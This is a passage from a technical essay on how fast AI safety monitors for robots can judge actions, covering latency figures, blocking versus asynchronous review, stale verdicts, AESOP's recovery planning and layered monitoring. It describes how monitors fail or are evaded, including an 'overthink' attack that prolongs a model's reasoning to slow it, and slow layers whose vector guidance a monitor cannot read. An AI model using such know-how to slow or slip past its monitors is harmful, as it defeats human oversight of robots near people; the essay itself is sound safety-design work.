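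The paper's abstract also mentions 480 Hz, a rate that applies to only part of the model. π0 consists of a vision-language backbone of about 3 billion parameters, which interprets the scene, and an "action expert" of 300 million, which turns the backbone's output into movements. In a timing test, Ma and colleagues ran one backbone pass alongside 16 passes of the action expert in 32.7 ms, just within the time of one camera image. At 30 images a second, the backbone therefore ran at 30 Hz and the action expert at 480 Hz.

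The paper sketches a design that feeds force-sensor readings to the action expert, so that the robot could react to contact in as little as 2 ms, but no robot in the paper ran such a loop. The 2 ms figure is consistent with the memory calculation. At 2 bytes per parameter, the action expert occupies 0.6 GB, which an RTX 4090 can read in 0.6 ms, and a pass took about 1.1 ms in practice. Such an expert could learn to stop when the force is wrong, but it would depend on the slower backbone to recognize that the robot is pressing on a child's hand. In the same design, the backbone could generate 30 tokens of text a second, so a 100-token explanation would take over 3 s.

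*Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) gives a more typical figure for a complete policy. Its model has 4.7 billion parameters and takes 80 ms to produce each chunk of actions on an RTX 4090. While the model computes, the robot continues through its old chunk, then switches to the new one at the action that matches the current moment. Answers take much longer on weaker hardware. In *vla.cpp*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026) ran six policies on an ordinary computer processor, and each answer took between 2.1 and 9.0 s.

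### The slowest answers

Most of these figures are averages or calculated best cases, but a safety budget must allow for the slowest answers. Nguyen and colleagues partly address this by reporting, for ten policies on an older consumer card, the latency that nine out of ten answers stay within, which ranges from 62 to 254 ms. A monitor that answers five times a second would still exceed that latency about once every two seconds, and the figure doesn't show by how much.

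Hardware can also add delays. Ma and colleagues found that their GPU had to warm up before it reached full speed, so they waited for the timing to settle before dropping the pen. A model monitoring a robot might have to judge its first scene before the GPU has warmed up, which would make it slower to respond.

Networks lengthen the tail of the latency distribution. Jiang and colleagues assign each network a fixed delay, such as 25 ms for 4G and 100 ms for a distant cloud. But a real wireless connection sometimes has to resend lost data, or drops out when the robot drives behind a metal shelf. An average of 273 ms over 4G and the cloud therefore wouldn't justify a budget of 300 ms.

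Written reasoning also makes response time vary, because a model keeps writing until it produces an end token or reaches a limit. Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, showed that an attacker can exploit this with inputs designed to prolong the reasoning. These inputs slowed the tested vision-language models by a factor of up to 6.96, and by up to 4.74 when printed. If Guardian slowed by a factor of seven, its 4.3 s verdict would take about 30 s.

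Capping the number of tokens a model can write limits its writing time. Guardian spends roughly 31 ms on each token if its reasoning is about as long at run time as in training, so a limit of 150 tokens would keep a verdict to around 5 s. But the model may hit the limit before it reaches a verdict. If it does, the software must treat the missing verdict as a refusal. A token limit doesn't prevent delays from a slow network or a busy server, so the robot also needs a timer on its own computer and a fallback that takes a known time, such as slowing to a safe speed when the timer runs out.

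This protects against late approvals, but an attacker who can slow the monitor can make the robot stop at any time, and stopping isn't always safe. A monitor that returns a score after a fixed number of passes avoids this weakness because it has no reasoning to prolong, though it can still be wrong and its network can still fail.

### Faster chips, smaller models and longer reasoning

The memory formula doesn't make 2 ms a permanent limit, and newer hardware may soon put all these numbers out of date. The B100 can already read a 7-billion-parameter model in 1.8 ms, at least in theory, and storing each weight in 4 bits would cut that to about 0.4 ms. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that even the fastest chips with conventional high-bandwidth memory cannot exceed a few tens of tokens a second for one user of a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. Chip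 designers have responded by putting more memory on the processor itself. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) describes Cerebras's chip, which is the size of a whole silicon wafer and so doesn't need to fetch weights from outside.

Compression does not always speed up a model as much as the formula predicts. Chen tried three ways of storing a model in 4-bit weights on the L4. Each should have cut the 62 ms per token to roughly a quarter, but the results were 59, 45 and 17 ms, depending on how well the software suited the chip. Nguyen and colleagues shrank one policy's file from 5.6 to 1.34 GiB and saw no change in speed until they also rewrote the arithmetic, which made the policy more than four times as fast. A fourfold speedup is still large, and the kind of tuning that Ma and colleagues applied to π0 might speed up Guardian and RoboMonitor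 by as much. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, can reduce the time further, although the small model may lose some of the breadth that made the large one useful.

But these improvements shorten only the judging step, and the fastest chips are in data centres, so a robot that uses them also has to wait for the network.

Developers may also use the gains to let the model write more. If each token takes a tenth of the time and the model writes ten times as many, the verdict arrives no sooner. Guardian's main version takes six times as long as the version that has learned from reasoning but answers directly, and is one or two percentage points more accurate. Faster policies can also let robots move faster. In *Realtime-VLA V2* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a robot works about as quickly as a person casually operating it, close to the limit of what its arm can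 do. At a given distance, doubling the robot's speed halves the time to harm, so a monitor would have to become faster just to keep up.

The designer of a monitor built for a specific job can fix the budget at 200 ms and use better hardware to get a better judgement within it. The prediction that reasoning will expand to fill the available time is more convincing for general-purpose models, because their developers compete on answer quality and their users will often wait.

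The cost of an AI answer of a given quality has fallen steeply in recent years, but latency does not necessarily fall with cost. Smaller models reduce both, but sharing a chip among many users mainly reduces cost, because the server reads the weights once and uses them to compute a token for each user. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) calculates that an A100 running a 7-billion-parameter model can produce at most about 145 tokens a second for one user, while its arithmetic units could handle around 10,000 a second across many users. In theory, sharing could therefore cut the cost per token by a factor of almost 70 without any user getting an answer sooner. Typical targets for chat services allow 0.5 to 2 s before the first token and 50 to 100 ms for each one after that. A service can meet these targets and still take 5 to 12 s to produce a 100-token verdict.

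## Blocking review and asynchronous review

When a robot's monitor takes several seconds to review an action, the robot can wait for approval before starting, which is called blocking review. Under asynchronous review, the robot starts the action while the monitor reviews it, so the verdict can affect only what hasn't happened yet.

If an asynchronous verdict arrives while the action is still going on, the robot can stop or change course, and the latency budget determines whether that is soon enough. If the action is already over, the verdict can only inform the next task. The same limit applies even to a monitor with full authority to stop the robot whenever its answer takes longer than the action. Guardian's subtask checks have this limit by design, because they come after the subtask and can only prompt a repair.

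Some failures don't need to be detected immediately. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor that checks whether a robot's successive action chunks are consistent and separately uses a vision-language model to judge whether the task is making progress. Erratic movement needs fast detection, but a stalled task doesn't need immediate intervention, so a slow model can check for it. Many faults in computer systems also develop slowly. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) tested a language model that reasons while new log entries arrive. On 34 monitoring tasks involving faults such as memory leaks, it was about as accurate as comparable sequential agents and found the problems significantly sooner.

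### When an action should wait

The choice between the two kinds of review depends mainly on whether anyone can undo the action. Suppose a monitor would refuse a fraction q of a robot's actions, undoing one costs c, and waiting for a verdict costs w. Acting first costs q × c per action on average, so it is the better choice when

q × c < w

If a robot puts one fruit in 100 into the wrong crate and needs 20 s to fetch it back, acting before the verdict arrives adds an average of 0.2 s per fruit. Waiting one second for every verdict would add five times as much. But a robot can't undo mixing bleach and descaler, so for that action c is the harm itself, and even a ten-second wait before each pour is small by comparison.

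*MOMO* (2026) shows how a designer can make an action reversible. A language model turns spoken requests into changes to a robot's stored movements, such as an extra point that the path must pass through. The software rejects values outside fixed bounds before it makes a change, which is a blocking check that needs no large model. The user can then inspect each added point and remove it. This review matters because the model interpreted requests as intended in 80 to 100% of cases, depending on the type of change, and sometimes altered the speed without being asked. However, the change is reversible only until the robot carries it out, because deleting a point can't undo damage from a collision.

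Many tasks combine reversible and irreversible steps. A cleaning robot can reach for a bottle and carry it to the bucket while the monitor is still processing, and needs to wait only before tipping it. If the monitor takes L seconds and the irreversible step comes t seconds after the start, the robot waits L − t seconds, or not at all if L is smaller than t. If reaching and carrying take three seconds, Guardian's direct verdict, at 0.68 s, would cause no delay, and its reasoned verdict, at 4.3 s, would make the robot wait 1.3 s before tipping the bottle. This gives the protection of blocking review with much less delay, but somebody has to identify the irreversible step in advance, which is easy for pouring and harder for a movement that becomes irreversible only when a child runs into the room.

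A robot can also do all its reasoning before it moves. The one in *Thinking in Text and Images* (2026) reasons for about 10 s, then produces actions at 10 Hz. This suits a tabletop where nothing else moves. The delay is a limitation near people, and the method can fail if the scene changes after planning.

### Stale verdicts

A stale verdict is a correct judgement about a scene that has since changed. Suppose a monitor receives an image of an empty worktop and approves putting down a hot pan. The approval arrives two seconds later, after someone has put a hand there. Blocking review doesn't prevent this, because the approval the robot waits for is still based on the old image. A stale refusal is usually less dangerous, but it can stop a robot from taking a path that is now clear.

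Peng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Brain, Fast Planner*, measured what staleness does to a pavement robot. The robot's planner generates candidate paths 5 to 20 times a second, and a vision-language model picks one from a camera image with the paths drawn on it. In simulation, when the robot kept following the model's last choice until the next reply, success collapsed once the delay exceeded two seconds. Peng and colleagues got better results by having the planner score fresh paths on each cycle and add a bonus to those that resembled the model's choice:

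score = planner's score + λ × e^(−age/τ) × similarity

Here λ sets the model's influence, and τ, typically 3 to 5 s, sets how quickly its advice fades. With τ = 4 s, the advice keeps 61% of its original weight after two seconds and 29% after five. With this method, success stayed above 80% at delays of up to 5 s. The exact path goes out of date quickly, but the preference behind it, such as staying on the pavement, stays useful for longer.

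The most accurate model in the comparison would still be hard to use because its median latency was 8.1 s. On difficult real scenes, it reduced the average distance to a human driver's path from 1.64 m to 1.16 m, but a smaller model achieved 1.21 m in 1.7 s. On routine scenes, the planner's own choices were better than the slow model's.

A monitor's preferences can fade over time, but its prohibitions should not. If a refusal faded, the robot would drive into wet concrete a few seconds after the monitor had ruled it out. A refusal should stand until a new judgement lifts it, while an approval should expire. Just before an irreversible step, the robot can also run a fast check that the facts behind the approval still hold, such as that no hand is near the worktop.

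### How AESOP makes time for a slow model

A fast-moving robot has the further problem that, by the time it receives an instruction to land in the field behind it, it may no longer be able to get there. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* with AESOP, which they tested mainly on drones. Its language models are now old, but several later systems build on its design, which combines a fast detector, a slow reasoner and a planner that ensures the robot can still carry out the options the reasoner might choose.

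The detector compares the current scene with past experience. Before the flight, an embedding model turns descriptions of uneventful scenes into vectors, lists of numbers that are close together when the descriptions have similar meanings. During the flight, it does the same for the current scene and looks for the most similar past one. In its simplest version, the anomaly score is

s = −max (eᵢ · e) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖e‖)

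where e is the vector for the current scene, eᵢ is the vector for a past scene, and the maximum is over all past scenes. The score is high when nothing in the record resembles the present. To set the alarm threshold, AESOP scores each past scene against the others and typically picks the value that 95% of them do not exceed.

An alarm starts the slow reasoner, a large language model that receives a written description of the scene. The model either classifies the anomaly as harmless, in which case the flight continues, or chooses one of several recovery regions, such as a car park or an open field.

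Meanwhile, the drone flies on under model predictive control. At every time step, this kind of planner computes a sequence of future commands, carries out the first and then plans again. AESOP computes a nominal plan towards the goal, numbered 0, and a recovery plan for each region it is keeping available. If u is a command, x is the drone's state and Rᵢ is recovery region i, the plans must satisfy

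uⁱ(t+k) = uʲ(t+k) for k = 0, …, K and all recovery plans i, j

xⁱ(t+T+1) ∈ Rᵢ

u⁰(t) = uⁱ(t)

K is the maximum number of time steps the reasoner may take, and T is the planning horizon, which is longer. The constraint with K makes all the recovery plans identical until the reasoner's verdict is due, so the drone can start following them before it knows which one it will need. Each recovery plan must then end in its own region. The last condition gives the nominal plan the same first command as the recovery plans, so that normal flight always keeps at least one region within reach.

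After an alarm, the planner shortens K and T by one at each step, which keeps the branching point fixed in time. The drone usually slows down, because at full speed it would lose some of its options. In one hardware test, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the alarm. The drone slowed until the language model had judged the keyboard harmless, then sped up again towards its landing site.

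### The theorem and its assumptions

Sinha and colleagues proved that AESOP has three properties if the planner can find a valid set of plans at the start:

1. The drone always respects its limits on states and commands.
2. At least one recovery region is always within reach.
3. If the reasoner chooses a region, the drone is inside it no later than T + 1 steps after the alarm and stays there.

The proof works by reusing old plans. At each step, the planner can drop the command it has just carried out and add one at the end that keeps the drone in the recovery region, so a valid plan always exists. Before an alarm, however, several plans reused this way would agree for one step fewer than required, so the theorem guarantees only one available region during normal flight. Once an alarm starts the countdown, the required agreement also shortens at every step, so all the regions available at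 the alarm remain available until the verdict. In their simulations, Sinha and colleagues made the planner look for plans with at least two regions so that the language model would have a choice.

The theorem assumes that each recovery region is control invariant, which means that from any point in it some permitted command keeps the drone inside. This condition is easy to meet when the drone has landed. The theorem also assumes that the reasoner answers within K steps and that the drone moves as the planner's equations predict. The equations in the proof do not account for gusts of wind. The model used in the hardware tests omitted the cushion of air that forms under a drone near a surface, and that cushion pushed the drone upwards as it tried to land on a box.

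### What the tests showed

In 500 simulated flights with a hazard at a random moment, AESOP reached the region chosen by the language model every time. A planner that maintained recovery plans but ignored the reasoner's delay succeeded in 23% of flights, because it flew on during the wait and often could no longer reach the chosen region. A planner that started looking for a recovery path only after the verdict succeeded in 15%. The 100% follows from the theorem when its assumptions hold, so the other two figures are more informative. They show how often planners fail when they don't account for the delay. None of the three figures measures whether the language model chose the right region.

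In a separate test on unusual scenes for an air taxi, GPT-4's accuracy in deciding whether to intervene rose from 0.79 to 0.90 when it reasoned in writing first. It caught 89% of the dangerous scenes instead of 65%, while its false alarms rose from 6% to 10%. But reasoning took far longer than the simulated flights allowed. The table shows how far a drone would travel during each delay at 2.5 m/s, the average speed of one of the simulated flights.

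| Step | Time | Distance at 2.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Small embedding model (MPNet) | 0.028 s | 7 cm |
| Larger embedding model (Mistral) | 0.32 s | 0.8 m |
| Limit assumed for the reasoner in simulation | 1.5 s | 3.75 m |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with reasoning | 3.10 s | 7.75 m |
| GPT-4 with reasoning | 18.88 s | 47 m |

Setting K to 20 s would allow for GPT-4's average latency, but the drone would then have to keep every option available for 20 s and would probably spend most of that time hovering.

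Real delays also have no firm upper limit. For the hardware flights, Sinha and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, timed 500 queries and set K to 4.3 s, within which 95% of the answers arrived. No answers came late during the flights, but there were few queries, and one answer in 20 should exceed such a limit. The theorem doesn't cover late answers. If the planner treated a default choice as the verdict when time ran out, the drone would again be guaranteed to reach some region, but that region might be unsafe, such as a roof that is on fire.

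The guarantee also doesn't help if the detector misses the hazard, because the reasoner then never starts. In a driving simulation, the small embedding model detected 69% of anomalous scenes and the larger one 95% when both were given a corrected list of the objects in view. When the larger model was given an object detector's raw output instead, its accuracy fell from 94% to 70%, partly because the object detector had little or no training on simulated images.

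### Reasoning before the alarm

Doing the slow reasoning beforehand can reduce the delay after an alarm. FORTRESS, the system presented by Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, takes this approach. While a drone flies normally, large models look for possible landing sites and list general dangers, such as high temperature or nearby people. These queries take 4 to 16 s each, but the drone doesn't wait for the answers. After an alarm, it checks descriptions of its surroundings against the stored dangers in 0.011 s and plans a path in 1.28 s on average.

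On data from a walking robot in a room under construction, the stored checks reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of safe and unsafe scenes classified correctly) of 0.90, compared with 0.87 for the best reasoning model queried on the spot. But the stored checks' accuracy depended heavily on the embedding model. The one that did best on synthetic boating scenes scored 0.97 there but only 0.73 on the robot's data, so an engineer would need data from the actual setting to choose well.

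Stored answers also work only for questions that somebody anticipated. *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (2026) compared retrieving a language model's stored risk assessments for pairs of objects with querying the model for a missing one. Retrieving all eight stored assessments took less than 0.02 ms, while a new query for the missing pair, a hot soldering iron and a power drill, took a median of 2.11 s. Stored answers can also become outdated. For example, a landing site that was empty a minute ago may now have people on it.

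Starting the review earlier can also help, and large models may be better at warning of an accident than at recognising one in progress. The vision-language models in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) rarely recognised the unsafe moment itself, possibly because images from the moment of a collision are often blurred or obstructed. However, several set-ups gave warnings before a large proportion of unsafe events.

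### A deadline for the robot

AESOP needs a limit on how long the language model will take. Iqbal (2026), in *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning*, removes this requirement by calculating how long the robot can safely keep following its current plan. The planner simulates switching from driving to braking at different times, up to 10 s ahead, and chooses the latest one for which

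clearance − possible deviation ≥ 0

at every checked moment while the robot is moving. The clearance allows for errors in predicting where pedestrians will walk, and the deviation allows for the robot straying from its planned path. The robot brakes at that deadline whether or not the model has answered. If an answer does arrive in time, the planner builds a new route and checks it against the current predictions before the robot adopts it, which guards against a stale verdict.

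In 81,000 simulated missions, a robot in a corridor used a 4-billion-parameter language model to interpret signs and delivery requests. When the model answered immediately, the robot made a wrong decision in 25% of sign missions and 37% of delivery missions. Full reasoning cut these rates to 1% and 2%. Driving until the deadline instead of stopping at once reduced late arrivals by up to 64%. On a computer that fits on a robot, the model took about 26 to 93 s to answer, so the robot would have stood still for most of each wait.

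The robot never hit anyone while moving, but simulated pedestrians walked into it while it was stationary in 23% of the main missions and 32% of the live ones. These rates are probably too high, because the simulated pedestrians never gave way and real ones usually would, but they show that a stopped robot can still be in the way.

### Holding states

A holding state is one in which a machine can safely wait for a verdict. A drone with enough battery can hover, and a robot arm can often pause above a table. AESOP's recovery regions are close to a formal version of this, but control invariance guarantees only that the machine can stay where it is, not that waiting there is safe.

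Some machines can't stop safely at every moment. A two-legged robot in mid-stride is falling towards its next foothold, so freezing its joints would make it topple. It has to complete the step and perhaps another one, then stand still with its balance controller running. A monitor can therefore stop the walk only after the current step. A car that stops in a fast lane risks being hit from behind. Its holding state may be a lay-by half a minute away, and at 30 m/s it covers 566 m in the 18.88 s that GPT-4 needed. The planner for such a vehicle has to keep a route to the holding state available before it is needed.

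*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) adapts AESOP's design for a small autonomous vessel and reports the same difficulty with boats. After an alarm, a vision-language model chooses either one of up to 15 short paths across open water or station-keeping, in which the thrusters hold the vessel in place. If the model times out or gives an invalid answer, the vessel keeps station. A human operator can take over at any time, but taking over may take more than 20 s even in simple situations.

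Station-keeping, or holding the vessel in place, is a reasonable default, though not always the best choice. Human raters found it acceptable in 45% of 40 harbour scenes and accepted the best model's choice in 68%, but with so few scenes the difference could partly be chance. In ten scenes with a fire, the model's paths increased the vessel's distance from the fire by an average of 3.5 m over a simulated minute.

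Taking longer to answer brought little benefit. One model scored 0.83 out of 1 for understanding the scenes and took 5.7 s, while another scored 0.87 and took 59 s, a difference within the margin of error. In the trial on the water, the chosen model took about 30 s. The trial didn't show whether the system would notice a hazard and respond in time at cruising speed, because the researchers triggered the alarm by hand and the method assumes that the vessel starts from rest.

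### The cost of waiting

Waiting for a verdict does more harm when many machines need one at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a confirmation check. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the spike in requests created a backlog that delayed cars and added to the congestion in some places. In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, said that such vehicles generally stop and ask for remote assistance when unsure. He attributed the disruption to an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars.

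Such a queue can grow quickly. Ten reviewers who each need 20 s per request can together handle 30 requests a minute. If 60 a minute come in, 300 are waiting after ten minutes, and the newest will wait another ten minutes for an answer. Timing reviews on an ordinary day would not reveal this delay. A shared language-model server can develop the same kind of queue, so AESOP's K would have to allow for the delay on a day when every drone in a city sees something unusual.

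The stopped robotaxis also blocked one another, and clearing the jam could require moving particular cars first, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy. A car that is safe where it stands can still block a junction, so a fleet's holding state has to account for other vehicles.

Developers can at least measure how often their machines wait. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes that a robot first stop safely, then back up and replan, and finally request a human operator. It recommends reporting how often the robot reaches each of these fallbacks alongside the collision rate, since a robot that avoids collisions by constantly stopping isn't useful. Waymo responded to the outage by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". That should reduce the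 number of requests for human review, but the cars must then get more of these crossings right without it.

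## Dividing oversight between slow and fast layers

A slow monitor receives fewer requests if faster monitors handle the checks that don't need it. In hierarchical monitoring, every layer of a control system has a monitor fast enough to keep up with it. A large model judges goals, subgoals and changes of phase, such as when a robot stops reaching for an object and starts carrying it. Smaller programs check the movements in between, and simple rules limit speeds and forces at the lowest layer.

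If a layer makes a new decision every Δ seconds and its monitor needs L seconds to judge one, the monitor keeps up when

L ≤ Δ

The overseer must keep up with new subgoals and also return each verdict within the latency budget. A large model has plenty of time to review one subgoal every ten seconds, but if a bad subgoal can break a glass within one second, the robot still has to wait for approval before acting.

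Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid robot that unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes. The robot performed 61 actions, or one every 3.9 s on average. The Guardian monitor takes 0.68 s to give a direct verdict and 4.3 s to give a reasoned one, so a single copy could keep up with this robot only by giving direct verdicts.

### Robots with two or three speeds

Figure's *Helix* describes the original Helix as two models running on separate chips in the robot. The slow one, System 2, is a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. It condenses the camera image, the robot's posture and the spoken command into a single vector 7 to 9 times a second. The fast one, System 1, has 80 million parameters. It combines the latest vector with newer camera images and outputs 200 commands a second for the arms, fingers, torso and head, without waiting for System 2. In training,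 Figure offset the two models' inputs in time to match the delay on the real robot, so System 1 learned to work from slightly old vectors.

Helix 02 adds a third layer, System 0, a network of 10 million parameters that runs at 1 kHz and keeps the robot balanced. It replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code, which an engineer could in principle search for the line that capped a torque. Any cautious behavior the network has learned is spread over its weights, where nobody can look it up, so a dependable limit on torque has to sit outside the network.

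Figure announced the next version, Helix 2.5, in September 2026 and tested it in 30 homes that the robot had never entered. A Chinese news report, 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), says that pretraining on a large dataset raised success in unfamiliar settings from 9% to 56%. That still leaves many failures for a monitor to catch.

NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 also has two halves. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *System Implementation*, a robotics project page, its slow half turns images and language into a vector, and a second network turns that vector into joint commands. But the two halves don't necessarily run at different speeds. In the standard set-up that Sun and colleagues used for comparison, GR00T runs both halves once and then plays 16 actions without taking in new observations. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer small enough to fit on a robot, this takes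 93 ms of computing and 320 ms of playback, so goal and movement both update about 2.4 times a second.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 divides the work differently. A reasoning model plans the task and passes each step as a sentence to a VLA, which can write a short line of its own reasoning before moving the robot. General-purpose models may soon do more of this planning. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) credits them with an "astonishing ability" to run robots and links to Google's work with a model called Gemini Hydrogen.

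### How long the slow layer's guidance lasts

Sun and colleagues' TIDAL runs the two halves of GR00T at different rates. The slow half computes for 41 ms and stores the resulting vector. The fast half then runs four times. In each run, it takes the arm's current joint positions and the output of a small motion detector, computes for 19 ms, and executes four actions over 80 ms. The robot therefore gets a new vector about every 0.44 s and a new set of four actions about every 0.11 s.

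In simulation, the robot had to catch a moving object, put it in a drawer and close the drawer. TIDAL raised success from 31% to 61% when the object moved in an easy direction and from 16% to 36% when it moved in a hard one. On tasks where nothing moved, success fell from 59% to 51%. The higher rate alone made little difference in the easy trials, where TIDAL without the motion detector succeeded 33% of the time, against 31% for ordinary GR00T. A high rate probably won't help a monitor either if it measures the wrong quantity.

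These simulations paused the simulated environment while the model computed. When Sun and colleagues let the object keep moving, TIDAL's success rate fell from 61% to 30%, and ordinary GR00T's fell from 31% to 9%.

They also tested how old the stored vector could get, using one task with stationary objects. Success was 72% when the robot renewed the vector every 16 actions (0.32 s of movement), 60% at 44 actions (0.88 s) and 20% at 88 actions (1.76 s). On this robot, guidance from the slow half stayed useful for a little under a second.

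Guidance from the slow half can stay useful for longer if the fast half learns to account for how old the guidance is. In *Asynchronous Robot Policies*, Dey, Van Gool and Paudel (2026) run the two halves as separate processes with no fixed ratio between their rates. The slow half is a vision-language model that writes a "semantic memory", a table of numbers derived from its internal activity. The fast half reads the newest memory, along with its age and fresh camera images. In training, Dey and colleagues paired each current image with a memory computed from a randomly chosen earlier image.

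On an A6000 graphics card, the slow half took 64 to 125 ms, depending on its size, and the fast half took 55 ms. A conventional policy runs the two halves in sequence, so it would need about 115 ms to react even with the smallest slow half. The new design reacts in 55 ms whatever the size of the slow half, but that is still far from Helix's 200 commands a second, or one every 5 ms.

Dey and colleagues tested this by moving an object 5 cm to the side just as a simulated gripper came within 10 cm of it. Their policy succeeded in 51.5% of attempts, compared with 9.5% for a conventional policy of the same size. When they knocked a rolling object off course, the figures were 45% and 13%. But on 120 varied tasks in another simulator, a larger version of their policy succeeded in only 20% of attempts, compared with 38% for π0.5, a policy from Physical Intelligence with much richer training data.

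The most important result for oversight comes from slowing down the slow half. With a new memory only once every two seconds, the policy still succeeded in 82% of ordinary simulated tasks, compared with 85% when the halves ran in step. With the same slowdown, the success rate of a version trained only on fresh memories fell from 82% to 2%.

This tolerance helps the robot but can delay a monitor's attempt to stop it. The task never changed during these tests, so an old memory of it was still correct. If a monitor tries to stop a task by giving the slow half a new goal, the fast half may keep pursuing the old one until the new memory arrives, which could take just over two seconds at that refresh rate. In the original Helix, the new vector should arrive within about 0.3 s. A refusal should therefore have its own path to the motors, such as a stop signal that the control software reads every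 cycle.

### Sentences and vectors

A monitor of the slow layer also has to understand what that layer passes down, and these designs differ in how readable that is.

| Design | Slow layer | What it passes down | Fast layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix | 7–9 Hz | one vector | 200 Hz |
| Helix 02 | works at the pace of goals | a series of vectors | 200 Hz, with balance at 1 kHz |
| GR00T N1.5, standard set-up | about 2.4 Hz | a vector | new movement at about 2.4 Hz |
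| GR00T N1.5 with TIDAL | about 2.3 Hz | a stored vector | new movement at about 9 Hz |
| Asynchronous Robot Policies | 0.5–5 Hz in the slowdown tests | a table of numbers | 55 ms per computation |
| Gemini Robotics 1.5 | once per step of the task | a sentence | a VLA |

A person or a second model can read "hand the knife to the boy at the sink" and refuse it. Helix's vector presumably encodes the same instruction, but no outsider can tell by looking at the numbers. Figure trained the two halves together, using errors in the movement to adjust the slow half through the vector. This process favours numbers that lead to good movements, whether or not people can interpret them. Retraining can also change what the numbers mean, so a tool that decodes one version may fail on the next.

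Text also makes it easier to decide when to call the monitor. A program can detect a new subgoal by checking whether the sentence has changed. A vector shifts a little with every camera image, so the designer has to set a threshold for how large a shift counts as a new goal. A threshold that is too low triggers calls to the monitor several times a second, while one that is too high may not trigger a call when the robot switches from slicing bread to handing over the bread knife.

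Designs that use vectors can be partly monitored in two ways. A monitor can read the user's command before it enters the slow layer, but it misses everything that the slow layer adds. Developers can also have the slow layer produce words alongside the vector. Dey and colleagues trained one version of their slow half to predict actions in language as well. However, the fast half acts on the memory and never reads those words, so the words and the memory could disagree. A monitor that read only the words could therefore approve a description that does not match the robot's actual guidance.

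Designers have good reasons to prefer vectors to words, which convey exact positions and timing poorly and are slow to produce. At the 15 ms per token that Chen measured on an H100, a ten-token subgoal would take 150 ms, slightly longer than a full cycle of Helix's slow half. A reasonable compromise might be to use words for each new subgoal, every few seconds, and vectors for the finer guidance in between. The monitor could then at least read the most important decisions.

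### Checking a command against the whole mission

A readable command can look harmless and still ruin the task. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, built a check for such commands. In their simulation, a car has to pass certain checkpoints, avoid restricted zones and reach its goal before a budget runs out. A planner issues high-level commands, some of which Tsai and Hariri deliberately corrupted, for instance by making the car skip a checkpoint. Before the car carries out a command, the monitor predicts the consequences for H steps and accepts the command only if

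(x(t+k), z(t+k)) ∈ S_p ∩ S_m for k = 1, …, H

Here x is the car's predicted state and z is its predicted progress through the mission. S_p contains the states in which the car is driving safely, with enough distance from other vehicles and the edge of the road. S_m contains the states from which it can still complete the mission. If any predicted step falls outside either set, the car ignores the command, slows down and follows its lane.

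| Monitor | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Restricted-zone violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Driving safety only (Simplex) | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Mission rules, present state only | 44% | 41% | 29% |
| Driving safety and mission, looking ahead | 73% | 59% | 15% |

Each monitor went through 108 runs. Simplex, a long-established design that switches to a trusted backup controller when the car is in danger, detected none of the mission faults because the car was driving safely towards the wrong place. The monitor that compared the present state with the mission rules detected many faults, but often too late to save the mission. In a separate comparison, looking four steps ahead instead of one raised the success rate from 52% to 72%, but the monitor with the four-step horizon also refused 8% of workable commands in runs without faults.

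The monitor also helped when a learned driving policy replaced the simple planner as the source of commands, raising success from 28% to 75% in 36 runs per method. But Tsai and Hariri injected only faults from the three categories that their monitor checks, so it would probably do worse on unanticipated faults.

Better detection would not have prevented most of the remaining failures. In all 30 failed runs in the main test, the car had already begun its fallback manoeuvre, and in 24 of them it also failed on ordinary driving safety. A top-level monitor can assess the command correctly and still depend on the lower layers to get the car to safety.

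The check took about 0.08 ms per step and used no large model. It could be this fast because the mission consisted of checkpoints, zones and a budget. A request like "Get the kitchen ready before my mother arrives" doesn't come in that form. A large model could translate it into a list of conditions once, before the robot starts, and a fast program could then test every command against the list. The program would also enforce any mistake in the translation, so the list deserves a slow and careful review.

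### When an approved goal goes wrong

The main objection to hierarchical monitoring is that both layers can miss a harmful action. With Sinha and colleagues' crushed chips, for example, a check on the plan would find no problem, and a check on force might not either, because the force on the bag may be normal for a gripper. The harm comes from applying that force to a bag of chips, and neither monitor checks force and object together. Such errors could be common. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes in a day of 10,000 movements.

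One remedy is to attach limits to each approval. The large model would approve picking up the bag of chips on condition that the grip stays below 5 newtons, the arm moves no faster than 0.2 m/s, and the approval expires after ten seconds. The fast layer needs no information about chips, since it only has to compare a force reading with a number. This is probably the most useful remedy, because it turns the large model's broad knowledge into limits that a program can enforce at 1 kHz.

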